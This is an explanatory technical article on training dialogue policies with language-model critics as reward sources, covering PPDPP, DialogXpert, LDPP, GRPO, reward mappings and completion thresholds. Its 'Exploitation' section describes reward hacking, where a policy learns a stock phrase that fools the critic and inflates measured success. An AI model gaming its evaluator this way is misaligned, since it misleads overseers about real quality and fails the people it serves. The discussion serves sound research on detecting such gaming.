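# Language-model critics as reward sources for training dialogue policies: reliability, score mapping and exploitation

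## Dialogue policies, rewards and why a language model is asked to judge

A dialogue policy is the part of a conversational system that decides what the system does or says next. Developers can train one to imitate transcripts of human conversations, or they can use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy holds many practice conversations, each conversation receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards whatever led to high rewards. Since about 2023, the reward has often come from a second language model, the critic, which reads the conversation and gives a verdict in words, such as "the patient feels better". A fixed rule then converts the verdict into a number. This lets developers train systems for conversations whose success no simple program can check, such as counselling and tutoring, but the critic's mistakes can also shape what the policy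 learns.

### A support conversation as a decision problem

Some dialogue policies choose a strategy for each reply, while others write the reply themselves. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy to support a distressed person over at most eight turns. At each turn, the policy picks one of eight support strategies, such as asking a question or offering a suggestion. A larger language model, which the training leaves unchanged, then writes a reply that follows the chosen strategy. In *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), another emotional-support system, the policy drafts a response, receives retrieved examples of counselling and writes a final version, so its action is a whole message.

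Deng and colleagues describe the conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. The state $s_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$. The action $a_t$ is the strategy or message that the system chooses, and the policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ gives each possible action a probability in that state. The person then answers, and the longer conversation becomes the next state. One complete conversation, from the opening message until the goal is reached or the eighth turn passes, makes an episode. Each turn carries a reward $r_t$, which may be zero, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

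$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right], \qquad T \le 8.$$

The expectation averages over the many different conversations the same policy can produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a successful ending earns 1, every other turn earns 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then success at turn 3 is worth 0.81 and success at turn 8 about 0.48, so training favours the quicker route. Other rewards or discount factors can favour quite different behaviour.

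A variant of this model allows for facts that the system cannot see. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, use it for booking systems, where the user has a goal from the start and the system must infer it from what the user says. Emotional support is harder because the hidden fact, how the person feels, is also what the policy should improve.

Training a dialogue policy takes many conversations, and holding them all with real people is mostly impractical, especially if those people are in distress. Usually a language model simulates the user instead, with instructions to play a patient, student, seller or customer with a given personality and situation. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists the known weaknesses of such simulators as bias, drift in behaviour and sensitivity to the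 wording of the prompt. If another language model acts as the critic, the whole training run can take place without human involvement.

### How a score changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. For every action in a batch of conversations, the algorithm works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that action more likely in that state, then scales the change by how well things went afterwards. In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, the gradient is

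$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(G_t - b(s_t)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $G_t$ for the return from turn $t$ onwards and $b(s_t)$ for a baseline, roughly the return that one would expect anyway. Actions that beat the baseline become more likely and actions that fall short become less likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged but makes it much less noisy. The quality of the support enters this formula only through $G_t$. If a clumsy remark happens to precede a high score, the remark gets the credit, and only many further conversations can correct the accident.

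Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that gets its baseline by comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), each answer receives a score $r_i$, and the algorithm computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages answer $i$. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Four equal scores give advantages of zero, so the group contributes nothing to training. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

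Conversation fits the scheme less well. All 64 answers to a mathematics problem start from the same question, but eight support conversations that share an opening message already differ by the second turn, because the person's replies depend on what the system said. Comparing their fourth turns therefore means comparing responses to different situations. *MICA* (2026), which trains support systems over many turns, argues that methods of this kind fail in emotional dialogue whether they pool whole conversations or group responses by shared state.

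Most such training also includes a KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities have come apart. The penalty is heavy when the new policy often produces text that the old one would almost never have written. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. According to Lambert, many recent projects that train models to reason drop the penalty altogether.

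### Rewards before language-model critics

Reinforcement learning for dialogue is much older than large language models. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they optimized the policy of NJFun with human users. NJFun was a spoken system that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. Such systems have tasks with a definite end, such as booking the restaurant the user asked for. Feng and colleagues describe the usual reward as a non-negative constant when the system achieves the user's goal and the negative of that constant when it does not.

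That signal is trustworthy but sparse. A whole conversation yields one bit of information, at the end, which doesn't show which turns helped and which wasted time. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a reward function for individual turns. They ranked several dialogues by an automatic score and fitted the function so that its rewards added up to a higher total for better dialogues. On MultiWOZ 2.0, a benchmark of tourist enquiries and bookings, the resulting systems were competitive with the best of the time. The method still needs a score that can rank whole dialogues, and such a score exists for bookings.

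For emotional support it does not. Deng and colleagues draw the line between objective outcomes, such as whether the system offered a suitable item, and subjective ones, such as relief from distress. Some conversations fall in between. A negotiation over a used bicycle ends in a price, and they measure a buyer's success as

$$\frac{\text{deal price} - \text{seller's target}}{\text{buyer's target} - \text{seller's target}}.$$

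If a bicycle's seller hopes for \$100, the buyer hopes for \$60 and they settle at \$70, the buyer scores 0.75. This score doesn't reflect whether the buyer lied about the bicycle's condition. In tutoring, a program can check whether the student produced the right translation, but it can't as easily check whether the student understood it or just repeated the tutor's answer. A program can also count the donations a persuader obtains, but the count doesn't distinguish donations made under pressure from others.

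Training a policy to imitate annotated transcripts requires no reward, but it does not optimize the conversation's outcome. Human raters could judge the outcomes, but Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgement at about \$1 or more, sometimes over \$10, compared with under a cent for one from a leading language model. These prices usually cover single exchanges, which take less time to read than an eight-turn conversation. Judgements also need to be fast, because the policy changes during training and every new batch of conversations must be judged. Deng and colleagues therefore used a third language model as the judge, alongside the two playing the helper and the patient.

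### Critic, reward model and value network

A critic here is a general-purpose language model that answers, in words, a question the developer has written about the conversation. It needs no training of its own. Deng and colleagues call their critic a reward model.

That name more often refers to a model that developers have trained to produce scores. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then minimizes

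$$-\log \sigma\left(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. *ESCRAG-R1* trains its reward model on preference pairs of this kind, made for emotional support. The output is a bare number without an explanation, and only differences between numbers carry meaning.

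Evidence is mixed on whether language-model judges or trained reward models give better scores. Lambert writes that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks designed to test such scoring. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects direct comparisons in which models that write out their judgement beat models that output only a number. In one, the models picked the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, with accuracy of 93.4% against 91.0%. But the winning judges had extra training for the task, and they chose among finished answers to problems with known solutions. Neither result is strong evidence of how well a prompted critic would judge a counselling session.

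A value network estimates how much return is still to come from a given state under the current policy, and the algorithm uses this estimate as the baseline $b(s_t)$. In the running example, it might predict after three turns a 40% chance that the critic will eventually say "feels better". It predicts the reward but doesn't set it. Older reinforcement-learning literature calls this network the critic, in "actor-critic" methods, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) follows that usage when it describes GRPO as a way to do without one. *MICA* likewise calls itself critic-free because it has no value network, but it still needs a reward, which it derives from changes in the person's state from turn to turn. A poor value network mostly makes learning slow and erratic, while a poor language-model critic changes what the policy is trained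 to achieve.

### Exploitation

Exploitation, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the critic's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Suppose the support system helps 30 people in 100, and the critic judges every conversation correctly unless the system closes with "I can tell you're feeling lighter now". That sentence doesn't help anyone, but the critic treats it as evidence of improvement and always outputs "feels better".

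This flaw hardly matters in a one-off evaluation. If the system uses the line in one conversation out of 100, the measured success rate is 30.7% instead of 30%. But when the system is trained against the same critic, conversations with the line get the full reward every time and the rest get it three times in ten, so each update makes the line more common. If training runs until every conversation ends that way, the measured success rate is 100% while the true rate is still 30%. GRPO can make the early updates large. When the line produces the only accepted conversation in a group of eight, that conversation gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for an accepted conversation in an evenly split group.

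The damage depends on the error being systematic. A critic that misjudged conversations at random would make good and bad support harder to tell apart and slow learning, but it would not pull the policy towards any particular sentence. Language-model critics are more prone to systematic error, since Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements have high noise and low bias, and those of language models the reverse. The policy must also be able to produce the pattern that the critic wrongly rewards. A policy that only picks among eight strategies is far less able to find a sentence the critic overrates than one that writes every word.

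Testing a policy on new conversations does not reveal exploitation if the same critic scores them. Lambert distinguishes exploitation from overfitting for this reason. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same test, while an exploiting policy does well on new examples of a flawed test. Detecting exploitation requires a gold label, a trusted measure of true quality that is not used in the reward. For the support system, this might be real people's reports of their own distress before the conversation and some days after.

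Short of that, a second imperfect grader can give some warning. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each part. They then trained a policy against one of the models, and its gains also appeared in the other model's scores until about 150,000 training samples. If both models had shared the same flaw, their scores would have kept agreeing. That is a real possibility in dialogue research, where the critic that supplies the reward often also supplies the reported success rate, as in the automatic evaluation by Deng and colleagues.

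## How a critic turns a conversation into a reward

Deng and colleagues introduced PPDPP, a "plug-and-play dialogue policy planner" that several later planners copied. Training changes only one of the system's four parts, a small planner that picks the strategy for each reply. The planner is RoBERTa, a language model with a few hundred million parameters that reads text but does not write it. In the main experiments, ChatGPT fills the other three roles: the helper that writes the replies, the user that answers them, and the critic.

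### One exchange in PPDPP

Each training conversation starts from a case in an existing dataset. For emotional support, the case gives the person's emotion, the type of problem and a short description of the situation, which becomes the patient's first message. The planner reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each of the eight support strategies (tutoring has five and negotiation eleven). A fixed table turns the chosen strategy into an instruction for the helper, so "Reflection of feelings" becomes an instruction to acknowledge how the patient feels. The helper then uses the instruction and the conversation to write one short sentence.

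The simulated patient then answers, also in one short sentence. Its prompt includes its emotion and problem but not the helper's strategy. ChatGPT can already translate English into Italian, so the prompt for simulated students also says that they don't know the translation of the exercise sentence.

The helper and user models both run at temperature zero, so each gives practically the same output whenever it gets the same input. Two conversations about the same case therefore differ only because the planner made different choices, which makes the effect of those choices easier to learn. However, the planner is trained with a simulated user that always reacts to the same words in the same way.

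### The critic's question

After every exchange, the critic receives the transcript and a multiple-choice question. In emotional support, the question is whether the patient's issue has been solved. In tutoring, it is whether the student has correctly translated the whole sentence. The critic may answer only with one of four fixed sentences, listed here from the lowest-scoring to the highest:

| Emotional support | Tutoring |
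| --- | --- |
| No, the Patient feels worse. | No, the Student made an incorrect translation. |
| No, the Patient feels the same. | No, the Student did not try to translate. |
| No, but the Patient feels better. | No, the Student only correctly translated a part. |
| Yes, the Patient's issue has been solved. | Yes, the Student correctly translated the whole sentence. |

The tutoring verdict is easy to check, but for the support verdict the critic must infer a feeling from a few one-sentence messages. Once the verdicts are converted to numbers, this difference in reliability is no longer visible. In negotiation, the critic instead reports whether the two sides reached a deal and at what price, and the price determines the reward.

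A single answer can vary from one attempt to the next, so PPDPP samples the critic $l$ times and averages:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathcal{M}\left(\text{verdict}_i(s_{t+1})\right).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the conversation including the user's latest reply, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the reward mapping, which assigns the values −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 to the four possible answers. Deng and colleagues take ten samples at a temperature of 1.1, which is high enough for the answers to differ. If six answers are "feels better" (0.5), three are "solved" (1) and one is "feels the same" (−0.5), the average is 0.55.

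Averaging the critic's ten answers makes the score finer-grained and, in the reported tests, more accurate, because random variation cancels out. Averaging can't correct a bias that all ten answers share, and they could easily share one because they come from the same model reading the same transcript.

### Stopping the conversation and scoring it

The critic has two jobs, and the average $v_t$ serves both. First it decides whether the conversation continues. If $v_t$ reaches the completion threshold, which is 0.5 for emotional support and 1.0 for tutoring, the conversation ends as a success. If it hasn't reached the threshold after the eighth turn, the conversation ends as a failure. The same average then supplies the final reward:

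$$r_t = \begin{cases} v_t & \text{if the conversation ends at turn } t,\\ -0.1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The step penalty of 0.1 pushes the planner towards shorter conversations. In negotiation, the reward for a deal is the buyer's share of the price range instead of $v_t$.

Deng and colleagues describe the threshold test inconsistently. In their main text, an average equal to the threshold counts as a success, but in their appendix, emotional support requires an average above it. In tutoring, equality must count because the threshold is 1.0, the highest possible average. In emotional support, where the threshold is 0.5, the difference matters when all ten answers are "No, but the Patient feels better", which average exactly 0.5. If equality is enough, that conversation counts as a success even though every answer indicates that the issue is not solved.

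Letting the critic stop the conversation also gives it more chances to make a mistake. A critic that scored only finished conversations would make at most one mistake in each, while PPDPP's critic can wrongly declare success after any of eight turns. If it did so 5% of the time, independently at each turn, it would count about a third of the conversations that never succeed as successes. A premature stop also removes evidence of the mistake, because the conversation ends before the patient can say that nothing has changed.

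*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), a later planner with the same kind of critic, reports that its critic sometimes ended support conversations too early and sometimes let tutoring conversations continue after the student had met the goal. Under PPDPP's rules, a late stop like that would add extra step penalties to good teaching.

### The update

When a conversation ends, training computes the return from each turn onwards and adjusts the planner's parameters:

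$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is one millionth, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.999, and $T$ is the turn at which the conversation ended. Deng and colleagues print a minus sign instead of the plus used here. Taken literally, the minus would make successful strategies rarer, and it is correct only if the expression is a loss that training minimizes. Their discount exponent also shrinks early rewards instead of late ones, but over eight turns at 0.999 this changes any reward by less than 1%.

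Suppose a support conversation succeeds at turn 4 with a score of 0.55. The reward is −0.1 for each of the first three turns and 0.55 for the fourth, so the returns from turns 1 to 4 are about 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, and all four strategies become more likely. If the conversation fails after eight turns with a final score of −0.5, the returns rise from about −1.2 at the first turn to −0.5 at the last, and all eight strategies become less likely.

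In both cases the opening strategy gets the lowest number because the most penalties come after it. This does no lasting harm, since the choice at turn 1 is compared only with other choices at turn 1. But it adds noise, and PPDPP does not subtract a baseline to reduce it.

Training runs for 1,000 conversations, roughly one for each of the 1,040 support cases in the training set. With up to eight turns per conversation and ten samples per turn, a run can need 80,000 verdicts from the critic. After training, the critic is removed, and the planner and the helper talk to users without any model judging the conversations.

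The critic has changed little since. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) uses GPT-5 as both patient and critic to evaluate support systems. It keeps the four levels, the average over ten samples and the success threshold.

### Giving credit to single turns

In the successful example, the second reply might have been a tactless suggestion and the third a good question that made up for it, yet the update makes both more likely. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which earlier actions led to a late reward, and PPDPP relies only on repetition over many conversations to address it. The problem is small with eight strategies and eight turns, but it grows with the length of the conversation and the number of possible actions.

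PPDPP also discards information that might help. The critic judges the patient's state after turn 2, just after the tactless suggestion, but training only checks that judgment against the threshold. It then records −0.1 whether the patient felt worse or slightly better.

*DialogXpert* uses the verdict from every turn as a reward. A frozen language model first reads the conversation and names the four most suitable strategies from the list. A small network, the Q-network, then estimates for each of them the total reward that would follow if the helper used it now. The system mostly follows the highest estimate, but during training it also tries other strategies. After the user has replied and the critic has scored the turn, training moves the estimate $Q(s_t, a_t)$ towards

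$$y = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

The first term is the critic's score for this turn, and the second is the network's estimate of the best reward still to come. Suppose the helper asks a question and the critic answers "feels the same", which scores −0.5. If the network's estimate for the best next strategy is 0.9, the target for the question is about 0.4. A question that brings no immediate improvement can therefore still be credited for improvement it leads to later. Training also stores each turn and reuses it in later updates, so the network learns more from each conversation than PPDPP does.

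This arrangement depends more heavily on the critic, because a mistaken verdict in the middle of a conversation now enters the reward directly. In the 2026 version of *DialogXpert*, Rakib and colleagues also say that one frozen model plays system, user and critic. They say this ensures that any improvement comes from the planner, lets the whole system fit in memory, and keeps the feedback consistent. Those are good reasons for a controlled comparison, but as a critic the model may rate highly the same sentences it tends to write as a therapist.

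The critic's evidence is also less independent. Its prompt includes a history of the patient's emotions, and the therapist prompt asks that same model to name the patient's emotion before replying, so the therapist being assessed may supply part of the evidence. Training can exploit this only indirectly, through the choice of strategies, because the language model itself never changes.

Rakib and colleagues tested *DialogXpert* without its list of four candidates, without emotion tracking and without reinforcement learning. None of these tests compares rewards at every turn with a single reward at the end, so they don't show how much the turn-level verdicts contribute to the system's results.

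Turn-level rewards raise a further difficulty. PPDPP's question asks about the patient's state, not about what the last reply did to it. If "feels better" earned 0.5 at every turn without ending the conversation, three such turns would be worth 1.5, more than solving the problem at once. Rewarding the change in the score avoids this, because the changes add up to the overall improvement:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - v_{t-1}) = v_T - v_0.$$

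Keeping a patient at "better" then earns nothing extra. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for emotional dialogue, similarly gives a turn credit for improving the simulated user's emotion and willingness to engage, which the user updates after each reply. A separate reward covers the final outcome, and *EIBench* uses only that reward for evaluation.

Some conversations come with just one score, given at the end by a person. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) proposes a method called LLM-GELI for this case. Its data are 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which last half an hour and about 159 turns on average. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript and one participant's rating, and divides the rating among the other speaker's remarks. It can give a remark a positive, negative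 or zero share, and the prompt tells it to make the shares add up to the rating:

$$\sum_t r_t = R.$$

A small reward model then learns to predict these shares from the text alone, and its predictions serve as rewards for training Llama 2, an older open language model, to write better replies.

Here a person scores the whole conversation, and the language model only divides that score among the remarks. As long as the shares add up to the person's score, a mistake can shift credit from one remark to another but can't change the total. This protection weakens when the reward model scores new replies, because no human total exists for them.

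The shares fit the totals well. For the version that sees only text, the squared error between the learned rewards and the participants' ratings was about 25, compared with 172 for the best earlier method that also had only the overall rating. But the shares can add up correctly and still credit the wrong remarks. To check for this, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* compares the rewards for remarks at which the listener looked pleased with the rewards for all others. With text alone, the difference was −0.001, practically zero. It rose to 0.012 when o3-mini also received descriptions of the listener's face and voice.

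Human raters still preferred the text-only version to the original Llama 2 on six of nine criteria. The division evidently helped training, but there is little sign that it identified the moments that pleased the listener.

### Training the model that writes the replies

PPDPP's planner chooses the strategies and their order, but ChatGPT still writes the replies. More recent systems train the model that writes the replies, using simulated conversations. A simple example is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which trains general-purpose assistants of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A simulated user with a particular goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, talks to the assistant for at most five exchanges. Two larger language models then read the whole conversation and each score it with a whole number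 from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores, and GRPO trains the assistant to increase it.

The policy now makes far more decisions. It writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_k \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid s_t, a_{t,<k}).$$

*EIBench* points out that standard GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. With five replies of 200 tokens each, 1,000 token choices share one score, whereas in PPDPP at most eight strategy choices depend on the final score. The user's words receive no credit, because the policy did not write them. With the larger set of actions, the model can learn things that no list of strategies contains, such as when to ask for a missing detail, but it can also learn whichever phrases the judges overrate.

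Unlike the critic, the judges only score the conversation and don't decide when it ends. In the system of Suh and colleagues, a conversation ends when the simulated user ends it or after five exchanges, so a judge can't stop it at a point where the policy looks good. *EmoLLM* (2026), which trains a model for emotional conversations, uses a cruder rule that treats phrases such as "thanks" or "I understand now" as signs that the conversation is over. People also say these things out of politeness in the middle of a conversation, so the rule can end it too early.

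Suh and colleagues also show the judges the user's goal, which the assistant never sees. The assistant has to find out what the user wants, and the judges can check whether it did. This is easier than judging satisfaction from the user's tone. Knowing the goal helps less in emotional support, because a judge can't tell from a written goal such as "feel less anxious" whether the user now feels that way.

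In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) have the judge rate the assistant after every turn and use the average rating as the reward. Averaging keeps the reward from growing just because the conversation is longer, as a sum of positive ratings would. But it also merges the ratings back into one number, so a bad turn lowers the credit that good turns receive.

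Their experiments also show how much such training depends on the judge. Training with a 14-billion-parameter judge produced a clearly better assistant, while early trials with a 3-billion-parameter judge brought minimal improvement. Using the larger judge took 2.24 times as much computation as training on the simulated user's own ratings, an alternative with its own risks.

*EmoLLM* rewards both individual turns and the conversation as a whole. At each turn, the policy writes several candidate replies, and the simulated user answers each one. The candidates respond to the same situation, so their scores are directly comparable. The turn scores cover the reliability of the reply and the quality of the model's reasoning, with a penalty for overthinking. The emotional outcome is scored only at the end of the conversation, so that score doesn't identify which reply helped the person.

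Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, give feedback on individual tokens. Their main reward comes from the task rather than a critic, but they found it too sparse, so they added a coach. After each reply, the simulated user produces a private thought and its next message, and the coach turns these into short notes on what the user needed. A copy of the policy that is given the notes then re-scores each token of the reply. Training moves the policy towards the copy's scores. Once deployed, the policy receives only the conversation. Coaching improved results with all nine simulated users tested, none of which were used in training.

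## How the choice of numbers changes what is learned

The critic gives each support conversation one of four verdicts, ordered from "feels worse" to "solved". Training compares average rewards, which depend on how far apart the numbers assigned to the verdicts are, as well as on their order. The developer sets those distances when writing the reward mapping.

Suppose a conversation consists of a single exchange and the helper has two strategies. Strategy A always leaves the patient feeling better. Strategy B solves the issue 70% of the time and leaves the patient feeling the same the other 30%. With PPDPP's values of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, A earns 0.5 and B earns

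$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = 0.55,$$

so training favours B. If the developer raises "better" to 0.6, the verdicts keep their order but A now earns more, and training favours a strategy that never solves anyone's issue.

More generally, let B solve the issue with probability $p$ and otherwise change nothing, and write $m$ for the value of each verdict. B earns more than A when

$$p > \frac{m_{\text{better}} - m_{\text{same}}}{m_{\text{solved}} - m_{\text{same}}}.$$

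With PPDPP's values the break-even point is 67%. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same values except that "better" scores 0.1, which lowers the break-even point to 40%. Its planner, LDPP, learns from recorded dialogues, with ChatGPT scoring every turn. If B works half the time, training favours A with PPDPP's values and B with LDPP's. Whether a patient would give up a certain improvement for an even chance of a solution is a question for patients and clinicians, but whoever writes the mapping has to settle it, knowingly or not.

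### Changes that make no difference, and some that seem not to

Some changes to the numbers are harmless. If a developer multiplies every conversation's return $G$ by the same positive number $a$ and adds the same constant $b$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[aG + b] = a\,\mathbb{E}[G] + b,$$

and whichever policy had the highest average still has it. A scale from −1 to 1 and a scale from 0 to 10 can therefore be equivalent. With four verdicts, the developer can fix the two ends freely, and only the positions of the two middle verdicts matter. In PPDPP, "better" lies three quarters of the way from "worse" to "solved". In LDPP it lies a little over halfway.

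The equivalence applies to the best possible policy, and a real training run may end far from it. PPDPP subtracts no baseline, so adding 10 to every return would make each update raise the probability of whatever strategy the planner had just used, good or bad. The updates would still favour better strategies on average, but they would be far noisier.

A KL penalty also breaks the equivalence. With rewards multiplied by $a$, the objective becomes

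$$a\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = a\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right).$$

Multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing by ten the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy can then move further, which gives it more opportunity to exploit the critic's errors.

The multiplication has to apply to every term in the return. If a developer multiplies the verdict values by ten but leaves the step penalty at 0.1, the penalty for each extra turn becomes a tenth as large relative to those values.

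Adding a constant to every turn is a different matter from adding it once to every conversation. Over $T$ turns, a constant $c$ adds $cT$ to the return. That is harmless if all conversations have the same length, but PPDPP's can end after any number of turns from one to eight. Take a conversation that ends at turn 2 with a score of 0.55 and another that ends at turn 7 with the issue fully solved. Ignoring the discount factor, which is nearly 1, their returns are

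$$-0.1 + 0.55 = 0.45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6 \times (-0.1) + 1 = 0.4.$$

The short conversation earns slightly more. If the developer adds 0.1 to the reward of every turn, the short conversation returns 0.65 and the full solution returns 1.1. If the developer adds 0.2, every unfinished turn earns a positive reward, and the planner earns a higher return by solving the issue at turn 8 than at turn 2.

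### The completion threshold

PPDPP's completion threshold for emotional support is 0.5, which is exactly the value of "better". Answers of "better" therefore count neither for nor against success, and the result depends on the rest. If $S$, $N$ and $W$ are the numbers of "solved", "same" and "worse" answers among the ten, the average exceeds 0.5 when

$$S > 2N + 3W.$$

One "solved" answer and nine "better" answers average 0.55, so the conversation counts as a success even though nine of the ten answers begin with "No". Six "solved" and four "same" average 0.4, so the conversation continues even though most answers are "solved". Ten "better" answers average exactly the threshold, for which Deng and colleagues give two different rules.

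A single stray "solved" answer can end the conversation. Suppose the patient feels better but still has the problem, and the critic answers "better" 95% of the time and "solved" 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent answers is "solved" is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and this risk recurs after every turn because the critic gives ten new answers.

Tutoring and negotiation have the opposite problem. Their threshold of 1.0 is met only if the critic judges in all ten answers that the translation is complete or that there is a deal. A critic that recognises a correct translation 95% of the time would give ten correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. Rakib and colleagues attribute the early endings in support and the late ones in tutoring to an inconsistent critic. If their system, DialogXpert, kept PPDPP's thresholds, those thresholds alone would tend to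 end support conversations too early and tutoring conversations too late.

LDPP's rule for success is stricter because the average must exceed 0.6 and "better" contributes only 0.1. At least six answers must be "solved" if the others are "better", and at least eight if the others are "same". He et al. say they raised the threshold from PPDPP's 0.1, but Deng et al. give PPDPP's threshold as 0.5. He et al. may have converted the old threshold to their own scale, since "better" is worth 0.5 in PPDPP's mapping and 0.1 in LDPP's. Either way, success rates under the two rules are not comparable.

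A threshold can change which of two systems looks better. He et al. report both the success rate and a "soft success rate", which is the average of the critic's final scores. In one test, the system tries to persuade someone to donate to the charity Save the Children. PPDPP succeeded in 74.5% of those conversations, against 63.0% for a small language model that wrote replies without a planner. The order reversed on the soft rate, where PPDPP scored 0.635 and the model alone scored 0.683. Since PPDPP crossed the threshold more often, its failures must have scored lower, its successes must have cleared the threshold by less, or both.

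### Quick relief or a full solution

In PPDPP, a score of 0.55 at turn 2 returns 0.45, while a complete solution returns 0.5 at turn 6 and 0.4 at turn 7, so waiting for the solution is better only if it comes by turn 6. The planner can't take the early improvement and then continue towards the solution, because the conversation stops as soon as the average score crosses the threshold. A patient who would go from "better" to "solved" over several turns may therefore never reach "solved".

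Deng and colleagues' human evaluation is consistent with this pressure. Three annotators compared PPDPP with Ask-an-Expert, which gets advice from a second language model before each reply and uses no reinforcement learning. PPDPP won 52% of comparisons on the helpfulness of its suggestions and lost 12%, but on comforting the patient it won 14% and lost 27%. These results can't establish the cause, because the two systems differ in much more than their rewards.

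A policy can learn to rush even without a step penalty. LDPP's reward is the critic's score at each turn, with no separate penalty for length, and none of the critic's four verdicts directly rewards finding out what is wrong. He and colleagues observe that LDPP rarely asks patients for details and often offers suggestions soon after they describe the problem. Annotators compared it with a version of the same small model trained to imitate the transcripts. LDPP won 6% of comparisons and lost 32% on identifying the patient's problem, but won 32% and lost 10% on suggestions. He and colleagues note that quick suggestions can raise the measured success rate while making the conversation worse in practice, and they propose designing rewards to correct this.

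### What no deal is worth

In a price negotiation, the developer can calculate the reward from the agreed price, but must still choose a score for negotiations that end without one. PPDPP's reward is the sale-to-list ratio, which is the buyer's share of the price range. For the bicycle in the earlier example, it runs from 0 at the seller's \$100 to 1 at the buyer's \$60.

Rakib and colleagues score negotiations that end without a deal as 0, the same as paying the full asking price. This is too low for a buyer who would pay at most \$80. A deal at \$90 scores 0.25, so training favors it over no deal, although the buyer would rather keep the money. A score of 0 is too high for a buyer who needs the bicycle to get to work and would pay up to \$110. The appropriate score for no deal is the ratio at the buyer's own walk-away price, which is 0.5 for the first buyer and −0.25 for the second.

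The score for no deal affects how hard the buyer should bargain. Suppose a soft approach always gets the bicycle for \$88, a ratio of 0.3, and a hard approach gets it for \$72, a ratio of 0.7, but only half the time. If no deal scores 0, the hard approach averages 0.35, slightly better than the soft one. If no deal scores −1, the hard approach averages −0.15, which is much worse. Deng and colleagues score no deal as 0 when they report results. During training, their general rule would end a failed conversation with the critic's average score, but in negotiation their "no deal" verdict carries −1. They don't say which of the two the planner receives.

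Their planner learned to bargain harder. When it had only imitated human negotiators, its average ratio was 0.2280 and it reached a deal in 66.5% of the 188 test cases (125 deals). After reinforcement learning, the ratio rose to 0.3376 and the deal rate fell to 61.2% (115 deals). Deng and colleagues expected fewer deals, since a buyer who pushes for a better price makes the seller less willing to agree.

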